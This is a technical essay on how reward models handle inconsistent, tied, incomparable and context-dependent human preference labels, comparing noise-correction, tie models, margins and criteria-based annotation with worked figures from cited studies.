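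Huang and colleagues trained on the inferred labels and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. On a benchmark of difficult requests, this raised the win rate of one DPO-trained model from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered another's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Weighting pairs without first estimating reliability didn't help the first model, whose win rate was 42.5%.

The estimation step also classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, and the researchers left ties out of training. Some of the benefit may come from dropping contested pairs rather than from estimating which annotators are reliable. Dropping the same number of pairs based only on how evenly the votes split would test this.

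The method assumes that each pair has one true label, so an annotator who always prefers shorter responses will look unreliable if most people prefer longer ones, even if that annotator would repeat every choice. Adding repeat labels to a reliability model would let developers distinguish erratic annotators from those with unusual but steady tastes. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, used repeated choices between gambles in the same way.

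### Relabel old pairs or label new ones?

Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that training on labels flipped with probability $\varepsilon$ requires about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as training on clean ones. If flips cause all the inconsistency, this factor equals $1/(2a-1)$, where $a$ is the rate at which repeated judgments agree, so 68% agreement means collecting about 2.8 times as many labels.

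This makes it possible to compare two ways of spending 30,000 labels when 20% of them flip:

| Plan | Pairs | Wrong labels | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 20% | 10,800 |
| Majority of three labels per pair | 10,000 | 10.4% | 6,300 |

Labelling new pairs is the better choice here if they are cheap to prepare. Labelling each pair three times is worthwhile if preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once, as it might for long research reports. Relabelling is also useful for test sets, where an incorrect label directly distorts the measured accuracy. Some repeated labels are also needed to estimate the flip rate.

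Several papers recommend spending new labels on close pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that choosing pairs with small predicted gaps works better, but it used an automatic judge instead of people and assumed that every pair costs the same to label.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a label carries the most information about the reward gap between two responses when they are tied. Random errors strengthen the case for labeling close pairs, because a 20% flip rate removes 64% of the information from a label on a tied pair but 91% when the gap is 3.

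Yet Sun and colleagues found that reward models often learned little from close pairs. They generated ten responses to each prompt and compared the two in the middle of the quality ranking. Comparing the best with the worst worked better, as did comparing responses to different prompts. Close responses to one prompt may be too similar to show which features people like, so the most useful pairs are probably close in score but different in content.

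### What happened when Wu corrupted the labels

Wu also tested how reward models respond to randomly flipped labels, using 160,800 pairs from a public dataset. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels, left the test labels unchanged, and trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion).

| Labels reversed | Drop in DeBERTa's accuracy (percentage points) |
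|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The average score gap between the better and worse responses fell much faster. Based on a fitted curve, the gap halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Wu warns that the usual accuracy check would therefore miss substantial damage.

However, part of the fall in the gap does not harm ranking. Flipping labels at a constant rate shrinks the gaps even if a model orders every pair correctly. With ideal training, it would at least halve any gap by the time 25% of labels were flipped. DeBERTa's result fits this. Gemma's gaps persisted at higher corruption rates than ideal training would allow, perhaps because its scores were overconfident after training on limited data.

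Accuracy, on the other hand, understates the damage because the test labels contain errors too. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels are noise, based on 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If the rate is 12.5% and the errors are random, the measured drop of 4.5 points corresponds to a true drop of 6 points. The noise rate could also be higher. It would be about 25% if all the disagreement came from researchers and annotators making random errors independently and at the same rate.

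DeBERTa also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them corrupted. So random errors in labels can lead to systematic errors in a reward model, at least a small one.

To see how this affects the choice of answers, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each model trained on corrupted labels select the best. The model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. The responses it selected itself scored 0.335 higher than random ones, but those selected by the model with 50% corruption scored about the same as random ones. Each corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so the problem could not be detected from those scores.

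Coin-flip labels should produce no gain, so the intermediate noise levels, where the gain shrank gradually, are more relevant to real annotation. The test probably overstates the loss, because the judge was the model trained on the original labels, and its own mistakes counted as good choices. Human ratings would be a fairer standard.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the size of their gap. Reversing labels on the pairs with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact, but reversing them on the pairs with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of it. Wu takes this as a sign that errors on ambiguous pairs are especially harmful.

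But random error wouldn't reverse all the close pairs. At worst, it would turn their labels into coin flips, reversing about half of them. Suppose annotators normally choose A over B 62% of the time. Coin flips would lower this to 50%, favouring neither response, while reversing every label would lower it to 38%, wrongly favouring B. Wu's selective test is therefore closer to a consistent bias on close pairs than to random error. The right test of random error would replace the labels on those pairs with coin flips.

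### Is a large dataset enough?

The case for not correcting random errors is fairly strong. Even if 20% were flipped, Wu's 160,800 labels would be equivalent to about 58,000 clean ones. Wu also cites earlier work in which reward models seemed robust until 30–40% of labels were flipped. If errors are unrelated to content and a developer only needs to rank responses, collecting more labels may be simpler than correcting the loss.

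A different training method may also help. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who made more errors on close pairs, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. With 40,000 labels, Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but models that classified each response separately as a winner or loser did better at higher error rates. The simulated errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so even a model with the correct error formula didn't always give the best results from limited data.

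Ghafouri and colleagues object that averaging doesn't remove errors that depend on content. They cite the link in PluriHarms between high inconsistency ratios and low harm ratings. This is weak evidence about random error because the ratios don't come from repeated labels. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering or weighting annotators this way improves reward models.

The objection itself is sound, though. Suppose annotators would choose a short response over a long one 73% of the time if they read both carefully. If 20% of the labels for each response flip at random, the short response still wins 64% of the time, and more data will make its lead clearer. But if hurried annotators switch 40% of their choices for the short response to the long one, and never the other way, the short response wins only 44% of the time. More data will then make a reward model more confident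 in the wrong ranking.

A retest may not reveal this bias, because annotators can be just as rushed the second time. Switches from short to long would then be as common as switches from long to short. Developers could instead have annotators judge a random sample of pairs again with plenty of time, then check whether the slower labels favour short responses more often than the original labels did.

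## What should a reward model do if annotators are indifferent or cannot compare the answers?

If an annotator is indifferent between two responses but the form has no tie option, their choice is close to random. This does little harm when many people label the same pair, because their labels split about evenly and a Bradley-Terry model correctly learns a reward difference near zero. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so an indifferent annotator's choice is recorded as a preference.

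If annotators choose at random between equally good responses, a flexible reward model may fit their choices using features that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose annotators flip a coin on ten such pairs, and the model can use 1,000 independent features, such as which response is longer or has more bullet points. Each feature has a 2 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels or contradicting all ten, so there is an 86% chance that at least one feature does. Training would put more and more weight on that feature, because doing so improves the fit to every label.

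Such coincidences become rare with thousands of pairs, but more data won't help if annotators tend to break ties the same way. If they choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of length. In reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1 for moving away from the original model, this gap multiplies the odds of producing the longer response by about 58.

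Human labels tend to favor longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule of preferring longer responses reproduces 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 57.7% of those in PRISM. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user wanted. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways DPO picks up an incidental feature. The feature may predict the winner directly, or it may correlate with real quality and be credited with part of quality's effect, and more data from the same source removes neither problem.

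### Models with a third answer

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model allow for ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, annotators report a preference only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A \succ B) - P(B \succ A)$$

With $\theta = 1$ there are no ties, and a larger $\theta$ makes them more common. In Davidson's model, from 1970, a tie has its own weight:

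$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + \nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}$$

The probability of preferring A has the same denominator, with $e^{r_A}$ on top. If the scores are equal and $\nu = 1$, all three answers have the same weight, so the probability of a tie is one third. (Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, double the tie term, so a parameter of 1 gives one half in their version.)

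Davidson's model keeps the odds of A against B the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. As *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains, it therefore satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which those odds don't depend on which other options are available. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't have this property, so the two models predict different results when a developer ignores ties. The table compares them for a score gap of 2, with parameters that make equally good responses tie a third of the time.

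| | Rao-Kupper ($\theta = 2$) | Davidson ($\nu = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators prefer A | 79% | 67% |
| Tie | 15% | 24% |
| Annotators prefer B | 6% | 9% |
| Bradley-Terry gap if ties become coin flips | 1.83 | 1.31 |
| Bradley-Terry gap if the developer drops ties | 2.52 | 2.00 |

Labeling ties by coin flip shrinks the estimated reward gap between two responses in both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, though the better response still scores higher. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the shrinkage for the Rao-Kupper model and prove that it never exceeds $\log((1+\theta^2)/2\theta)$, or 0.22 when $\theta = 2$, where a larger $\theta$ means more ties. Dropping ties leaves the gap unchanged in Davidson's model but exaggerates it in the Rao-Kupper model. Developers could test which model fits better by giving some annotators a tie option and others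 a forced choice on the same pairs.

The tie parameter depends on the instructions as well as the responses, so a parameter estimated in one project may not suit another. In *HREF* (2024), by Lyu, Wang and colleagues, annotators could choose "tie" when two responses were indistinguishable in quality, and did so in 4.9% of judgments. In the memory study, participants chose "about the same" in 18%.

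### Does training on ties help?

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both tie models in DPO, on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, made the results worse. When they added tied pairs using either tie model, the results were about as good as from clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the original model.

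In these experiments, training on ties mainly kept the reward model from being overconfident. When Chen, Yang and colleagues trained on clear pairs only, the score gaps on new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model scored one of two nearly equal translations much higher than the other. With the Rao-Kupper version, which also trains on ties, the standard deviation was 1.3.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also found gains from the Rao-Kupper model, but language models labelled their ties. One labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as tied, and the other labelled 3,553. The advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data and was clear when there were only ties. Training only on ties favours the Rao-Kupper model, because it learns to favour neither response, while ordinary DPO learns from labels that are close to noise.

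A simpler method counts a tie as half a win for each side. The loss is then $-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap, and it is lowest when the gap is zero. On average, this has the same effect as choosing the winner by coin flip, but without the randomness that a flexible model could fit. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) that such labels reduce the risk of overfitting if they match the population's preferences on average. The gap still shrinks if people who lean towards one answer often choose "tie".

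They trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs labeled by a larger reward model instead of people, and varied the share of ties. The table shows the small models' accuracy on a separate benchmark.

| Share of ties | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

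Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that some ties improve learning, but the differences they found are small and inconsistent. A more striking result is that accuracy barely fell when ties replaced three quarters of the pairs with a clear preference. Training on ties alone fails because a model can fit every label by giving all responses the same score.

Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *Reward Lightning* (2026) and *SoliReward* (2025), which train reward models for generated video, report that including ties in training limits large, misleading score gaps. *RENEW* (2026) compared training with and without ties for models of simple puzzle environments and found no consistent difference.

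Developers can also make ties on purpose. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) pair a good response with a copy that differs only in incidental features, and label either one the winner with equal probability. Training on these ties tends to reduce any weight the model has put on those features. A tie has no such effect if the model already scores both versions equally, so the researchers select the ties with the largest score gaps.

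In one test, a model with a billion parameters recommended hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were positively correlated with quality in training but negatively correlated with it in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random. The researchers knew which details were irrelevant in this controlled task, but in ordinary text, changing an answer's length may also change its quality. According to a comment exchange under the LessWrong forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the method also can't correct errors in judging that two responses are tied.

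### Dropping, weighting and margins

Many developers drop ties and weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed all ties and 382 slight preferences, which left 291 of its 821 judgments. Liu, Pan and colleagues report that the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference and trained only on the two strongest.

The remaining pairs are easier than those the model will have to score in use. The memory study's model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences. If it predicted only 55% of slight ones, its accuracy on both together would be about 63%. Training only on easy pairs also gives the model no examples of when the gap between two scores should be small.

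Dropping tied pairs can remove disagreement as well as indifference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each answer and discards pairs whose votes split evenly. This removes pairs that all annotators consider equal, but also pairs on which half the annotators firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use the stated strength of a preference. The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by a weight of 1 to 3. The Llama 2 team subtracted a margin $m$ of up to 3 from the score gap $\Delta$, which gives the loss $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$. A third team used soft labels, counting "significantly better" as 95% of a win and "slightly better" as 75%.

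These methods respond differently to inconsistent annotators. Suppose annotators choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and state the same strength whichever they choose. With unlimited data, the methods would learn these gaps:

| Method | All labels "significantly better" | All labels "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Weighted loss | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Margin (3 or 1) | 4.10 | 2.15 |
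| Soft label (0.95 or 0.75) | 1.21 | 0.62 |

Weighting labels by strength doesn't change the gap in this case, but it makes a mistaken "significantly better" count three times as much as a careful "slightly better" elsewhere in the data. Adding a margin makes the model predict a preference with near certainty even though people contradict it a fifth of the time. Soft labels make the predictions too cautious, because they add uncertainty to labels that already vary.

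Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the thresholds between levels of preference from the data, so that one range of score gaps corresponds to a tie, the next to "slightly better", and so on. If annotators have only three options and the thresholds are symmetrical, this is the Rao-Kupper model. Learning the thresholds also answers an objection from Liu, Pan and colleagues, who consider the Rao-Kupper model unnecessary for rewards and hard to extend to more levels because developers would have to tune each parameter by hand.

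Across two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks, the symmetrical version averaged 71%, compared with 69% for margins, 69% for weights and 67% for soft labels. It beat all three in seven of the 12 comparisons. When it made an error, the score gap averaged 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Part of this difference may be a change of scale, because the method penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small.

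A reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach. Two responses with the same average score could then have narrow distributions if people agree they are equally good, or wide ones if people disagree. But forced choices split 50–50 in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

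Tie labels could help a reward model estimate how much the difference between two answers' scores varies. Suppose annotators report a tie when the scores they have in mind differ by less than 0.5. If the difference is normally distributed around zero, they will report a tie 68% of the time when its standard deviation is 0.5, but only 20% of the time when it is 2. The developer still has to turn each distribution into one number for reinforcement learning, and using only the average would discard the information about spread.

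### Why incomparable answers need different treatment

All these methods assume that two responses are about equally good if neither wins. This is wrong for incomparable responses, such as the legally precise response A and the warm response B in the earlier example of telling an employer about an illness. In that example, A+ was A with the number of an advice line added.

Suppose annotators prefer A+ to A 95% of the time but can't choose between B and either version of A. If the developer records each comparison with B as a tie, worth half a win per side, the best-fitting scores are −0.66 for A, 0 for B and 0.66 for A+. The model then predicts that A+ beats A only 79% of the time, and that A+ beats B 66% of the time although annotators had no preference. Better training can't fix this, because when each answer has a single score, the gap between A+ and B has to equal the gap between A+ and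 A plus the gap between A and B.

Developers can avoid this problem by scoring each quality separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and Liu, Ge and Zhu cite 2023 work that trained one model for helpfulness and another for harm. Developers can then use a partial order, which ranks one response above another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one.

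That rule is often too strict to be useful. If responses vary independently on five qualities, one is better on all five in only one pair out of 16. A more practical rule ranks one response above another if it scores higher at every weight within an allowed range. Suppose legal help may count for 40% to 60% of the total, with warmth making up the rest. With the earlier scores of 8 and 4 for A and 4 and 8 for B, A wins at one end of the range and B at the other, so neither ranks higher. A+ beats A throughout the range but still doesn't beat B. If A's warmth rose from 4 to 6, A would beat B at every weight in the range.

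A reward model that scores qualities separately needs labels for each one, because an overall "tie" doesn't show whether the responses have opposite strengths. *EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing, uses ratings of separate qualities to split some ties into two examples with opposite labels. If a model learns only one overall score, those labels have the same effect as half a win for each response, and the information about separate qualities is lost. If annotators say they can't compare two responses, the developer should therefore leave the pair out of training for the overall score but still use it to train the separate scores.

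### What to do when neither answer is preferred

If the user would be indifferent between two answers, the system can give the shorter one, give the one that takes less compute, or pick at random. The reward model should give both answers the same score, so that training doesn't change the original model's odds of giving one rather than the other. This also preserves variety, because the model doesn't learn to avoid one of two good answers.

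If the answers are incomparable, the choice may matter a great deal to the user. For example, if one answer gives legal details and the other helps with the wording, the system could ask which the user wants, or combine both. When asking isn't worthwhile, it can give either answer, as long as no available alternative is clearly better.

The system shouldn't treat incomparable answers as interchangeable over several steps. Suppose answer A+ is better than A, and annotators can't compare B with either. If the system replaces A+ with B because neither is better, and later replaces B with A for the same reason, the user ends up with a worse answer than they started with. Developers who accept any new model that is "no worse" than the last face the same risk, so they should also compare each new model with earlier versions.

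There is still a good practical case for a single score. Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, and choosing the best of 64 answers requires a ranking. Separate scores cost more to collect, and developers must still decide how to weigh the qualities. It is also unclear how often annotators find responses incomparable, since ordinary tie labels don't distinguish this from indifference. A developer could estimate how often this happens by running the small-improvement test on a few hundred tied pairs.

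## What should a reward model do if preferences are constructed during the asking?

A corrected loss is meant to recover the labels that annotators would have given without slips. If annotators form their preferences while answering, there may be no settled preference to recover. Someone who reads two responses carefully on Monday and again on Thursday, and sincerely prefers a different one each day, hasn't made an error. Before choosing a loss, the developer has to decide what the reward model should predict.

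The PRISM annotator who gave two very different scores to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model may be such a case, since the answer can look balanced or evasive. Suppose a project asks annotators to compare that answer with one that takes a side. If the previous pair in the queue included a biased answer, 80% prefer the neutral one. If the previous pair included an answer that dodged its question, only 30% do. The developer could then aim for any of these targets:

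| What the reward model predicts | Score gap in favour of the neutral answer |
|---|---|
| The choice under one fixed procedure | 1.39 if the procedure starts with the biased example, −0.85 if it starts with the evasive one |
| The average over both procedures | 0.20 |
| The choice, given the procedure | Both 1.39 and −0.85, each for its own setting |
| The choice after reflection or discussion | Unknown until annotators have reflected |

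The simplest target is the preferences that one fixed procedure elicits, and a retest under the same conditions may show high reliability. But the reward model will learn the procedure's effect as if it were answer quality. A developer who happened to use the other example would train a model with the opposite preference.

Averaging makes the result less dependent on one procedure, but it still depends on the mix. The gap is 0.73 in favour of the neutral answer with three biased examples for every evasive one, and 0.30 in favour of the other answer with the opposite mix. A nearly even average also does not ensure that the model keeps giving both kinds of answer, because in reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1, a gap of only 0.20 multiplies the odds of producing the neutral answer by about 7.

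A model that predicts the choice for each procedure keeps all this information. But users who ask about Kanye haven't just seen an example of bias or evasion, so the developer still has to pick a prediction to train on.

Reflection might settle the matter if annotators notice both considerations and conclude that one is more important here. It might also leave the annotators split, or produce a result that depends on who speaks first.

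### The same problem in welfare economics

Economists face this difficulty when they evaluate policies for people whose choices depend on how someone presents the options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call a feature of the setting an ancillary condition if it can change what people choose but shouldn't matter to whoever evaluates the outcome. An arbitrary number that people see beforehand is one example. They rank $x$ above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

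$$x \, P^* \, y \iff y \notin C(X, d) \ \text{ for every } (X, d) \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of options, $d$ is the ancillary condition, and $C(X,d)$ contains the options the person is willing to choose. If choices between two options conflict, those options stay unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking has no cycles.

In the noise experiments by Ariely and colleagues, people asked for more money to hear a longer noise, whichever price they had considered first. The criterion therefore ranks a short noise above a long one. But whether people would accept 50 cents to hear 30 seconds of noise depended on that first price, so the criterion can't rank accepting that offer against refusing it.

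For the role-model question, the criterion would probably rank both answers above one that just repeats the question, but rank neither above the other. Developers would have to loosen the criterion for real labels, because it counts even a single slip as a choice. If 1% of labels are slips, the chance that 200 labels contain no slips is only 13%.

Bernheim and Rangel also suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the options by asking whether a condition still applies when somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. The previous pair in an annotator's queue no longer applies when a system answers a user, so a reward model should average over it. The user's reason for asking still applies, so the model should take it into account. For example, a pupil preparing for a debate may want both sides of an issue, while a parent looking for a second opinion may not.

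Bernheim and Rangel think some choices deserve no weight because the person misunderstood the options. If someone chooses $x$ after hearing a description and $y$ after partly reading one in a dark room, the choice of $x$ is the better guide. Developers can likewise discard a label if the annotator evidently didn't read the response. This doesn't help if the annotator read the neutral answer properly both times. Asking the annotator which score should count doesn't settle it either. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, that is one more choice in another setting, and giving it priority requires a judgment that the choices can't justify.

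### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. They describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but nothing shows which value is mistaken.

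Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. With perfect reasoning, Joe would know exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He might still have no fixed way to weigh health against enjoyment, and could keep taking whichever is at the front without making a reasoning error. Similarly, an annotator with unlimited time could recognise that the neutral answer is both fair and unhelpful, and still have no fixed way to weigh fairness against helpfulness.

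Reflection can also create a preference instead of uncovering one. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices between gambles violated his axioms. He redescribed the gambles, considered what he preferred in a simpler third choice, and then reversed one of his two original choices. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it led him to the uniquely correct answer.

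*The econ within or the econ above* replies that preference purification doesn't need an inner rational agent if it rests on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. But coherence wouldn't decide between balance and directness here, because an annotator could coherently value either one more. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, approaches differ mainly in whether they infer a person's preferences by requiring them to be independent of context or by deferring to the consumer. Developers face a similar choice when annotators' answers depend on the procedure.

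The critique still allows that some choices are mistakes. Infante and colleagues agree that paying more than necessary for the same electricity is one. Preferring an answer with a wrong date because it sounds confident is a similar error, and a fact check should correct it.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Somebody has to choose the wording, the examples and the order, just as the cafeteria's director has to put something at the front. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build this into a model in which the state of the world $x$, a person's preferences $\theta$ and their beliefs $b$ change together:

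$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Training shapes the AI's action $a_t$, but designers and institutions set $m_t$, the way the interaction presents options and asks for answers. Some of what a reward model learns as human preference may therefore come from the developer.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) openly influences people's answers so that they fit the preference model the training algorithm assumes. It does this by redesigning the interface and, in one experiment, by changing only the question. The paper justifies this on the grounds that people have an underlying reward function, which the intervention doesn't change and the better-fitting answers help to recover. If people construct their preferences while answering, this justification fails because there is no fixed function to recover.

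A high retest rate isn't enough to justify a procedure for collecting preferences, since showing every annotator the same biased example could raise it. A better justification would be that the procedure reflects how the system will be used, for instance by telling annotators the user's purpose. The developer could also publish how many verdicts change under a reasonable alternative procedure, so that people who disagree with the choice can see how much it affects the results.

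### Do the proposed remedies work?

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check before training whether answers stay the same after a delay or a change in wording or order, and whether answers to related items are consistent. They would give non-attitudes little or no weight. For constructed preferences, they recommend better elicitation and cautious interpretation, which leaves open what a reward model should learn from the existing labels.

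One of their suggestions is to weight each annotator's part of the loss, $\mathcal{L}_a$, by a reliability score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \text{Reliability}_a \cdot \mathcal{L}_a$$

Weighting annotators by their consistency handles carelessness better than it handles constructed preferences. If all annotators answer factual questions consistently but change their answers to contested ones, they get similar weights, and the contested labels count as much as before. Filtering out the unstable items would remove those labels, but the reward model would then have to score answers on contested topics, such as Kanye, using what it learned from other topics. Nobody has yet shown that either method improves the trained model.

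In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the error rate of Bradley-Terry models was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the answers used for testing were unstable too. But in three of four comparisons, the models for unstable participants got significantly worse as more questions came between the training answers and the test answers, which fits the earlier signs that some people's standards drifted.

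Annotators can agree more after discussing their differences. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. The discussion may have exposed overlooked errors, or the more confident annotator may have prevailed. Asking each annotator again in private a week later would help distinguish these explanations.

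Thinking longer doesn't guarantee more stable answers. Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer over the repeated kidney choices were somewhat less consistent, even after adjusting for estimated difficulty, although feeling torn could explain both the slower answers and the inconsistency.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking users for a judgment immediately and again after they have seen the consequences. A parent could reconsider the neutral answer after talking to their child. The later judgment would draw on more information, but people can still be wrong about their reasons. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people's explanations did not match what drove their choices. It suggests people cite urgency partly because this sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort.

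Kanwal and Tran would require that people endorse the outcome by the standards they end up with. A system could meet this requirement by changing those standards, so Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far it may shift people's preferences and beliefs. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and a developer would still have to work out how to measure endorsement and these shifts.

Another remedy is to set explicit criteria. Wu recommends that annotators state their criteria before choosing, but didn't test this. For the role-model question, the project would at least have to state whether balance or directness counts for more. During pilot work for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), telling annotators to focus on major errors and omissions was a key step in raising their agreement with each other.

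Written criteria still leave room for interpretation. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators applied the same criteria to 50 images of each object. They agreed on 92% of the images of pallanguzhi, a traditional board game, but on only 64% of the images of guide canes.

Criteria can also raise agreement without making judgments more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made language models agree more with each other about summaries. The correlation between their judgments and expert ratings changed by only −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

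Overall comparisons worked better than explicit criteria in a study of legal work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks with AI-written documents at three intended quality levels, created by varying the prompt. When lawyers compared two documents, they chose the intended better one 66.9% of the time, and took less than half the time scoring took. Rubric scores ranked the intended better document first only 54.2% of the time. The result depends on these particular rubrics and on whether the prompts produced the intended differences in quality. Yang and colleagues also cite work in which models trained with rubrics did better than models trained on preferences.

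Five experts who judged the aesthetics of images for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) also agreed more when comparing images than when scoring them. The difference was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour. But all these studies measured agreement between people or with an intended ranking, not whether people would repeat their own judgments.

The closest retest evidence comes from the translation study by Kocmi and colleagues. Annotators who had to classify each error were somewhat less consistent about where they marked errors than annotators who didn't, so more detailed criteria don't always make people more consistent. No experiment seems to have tested whether criteria or discussion change retest agreement when people choose between chatbot answers.

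The most relevant evidence on trained models comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which found that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format. Specifying what each preference was about improved the labels from language models and helped avoid such conflicts. Reward models trained on well-structured, verified data with clear annotation protocols did substantially better on all benchmarks. These improvements were made together, so it is unclear how much specifying the criteria helped on its own.

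### Is a 75% preference good enough?

There is a good case, which Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept, for training on constructed preferences anyway. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of settings, a reward model can learn a gap of 1.10 and predict their next choice better than chance, whether or not the preference existed before anyone asked. A richer model can also include the effect of the setting $c$ on a given comparison:

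$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b_c)$$

This works well if the settings in the data resemble those in use and the variation comes from considerations that matter to users. It also works for effects that nobody wants the model to learn, such as a response's position on the screen, because developers can randomize the position and estimate its effect.

The 75% is less informative if it depends on which settings the developer included. One annotator might choose A 75% of the time in every setting, while another always chooses A in three settings and always chooses B in a fourth. If the data includes each setting equally often, both annotators choose A 75% of the time overall. But if the fourth setting makes up 60% of actual use, the second annotator would choose A only 40% of the time in actual use, while the first would still choose it 75% of the time. The developer could distinguish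 the two by repeating questions within a setting, because the first annotator would repeat 62.5% of their choices and the second would repeat all of them.

Extra parameters can't make up for missing variation. If all the labels come from one setting, a gap of 1.39 could reflect a real difference between the responses and no effect of the setting, or an effect of the setting and no real difference. Collecting labels in several settings solves this statistical problem, but the developer still has to decide which settings count, and how much, before $r_A - r_B$ has a definite meaning. The 75% also doesn't show whether the choices reflect considerations that should count, because someone with no opinion of the content who picks the longer response three times out of four would produce the same figure.

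### Should preferences have a smaller role?

Developers could check facts and test code directly, set fixed limits on harmful content, and use preferences only to choose among the answers that pass. Ghafouri and colleagues say verifiable rewards and synthetic data may make human feedback less central, but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on it.

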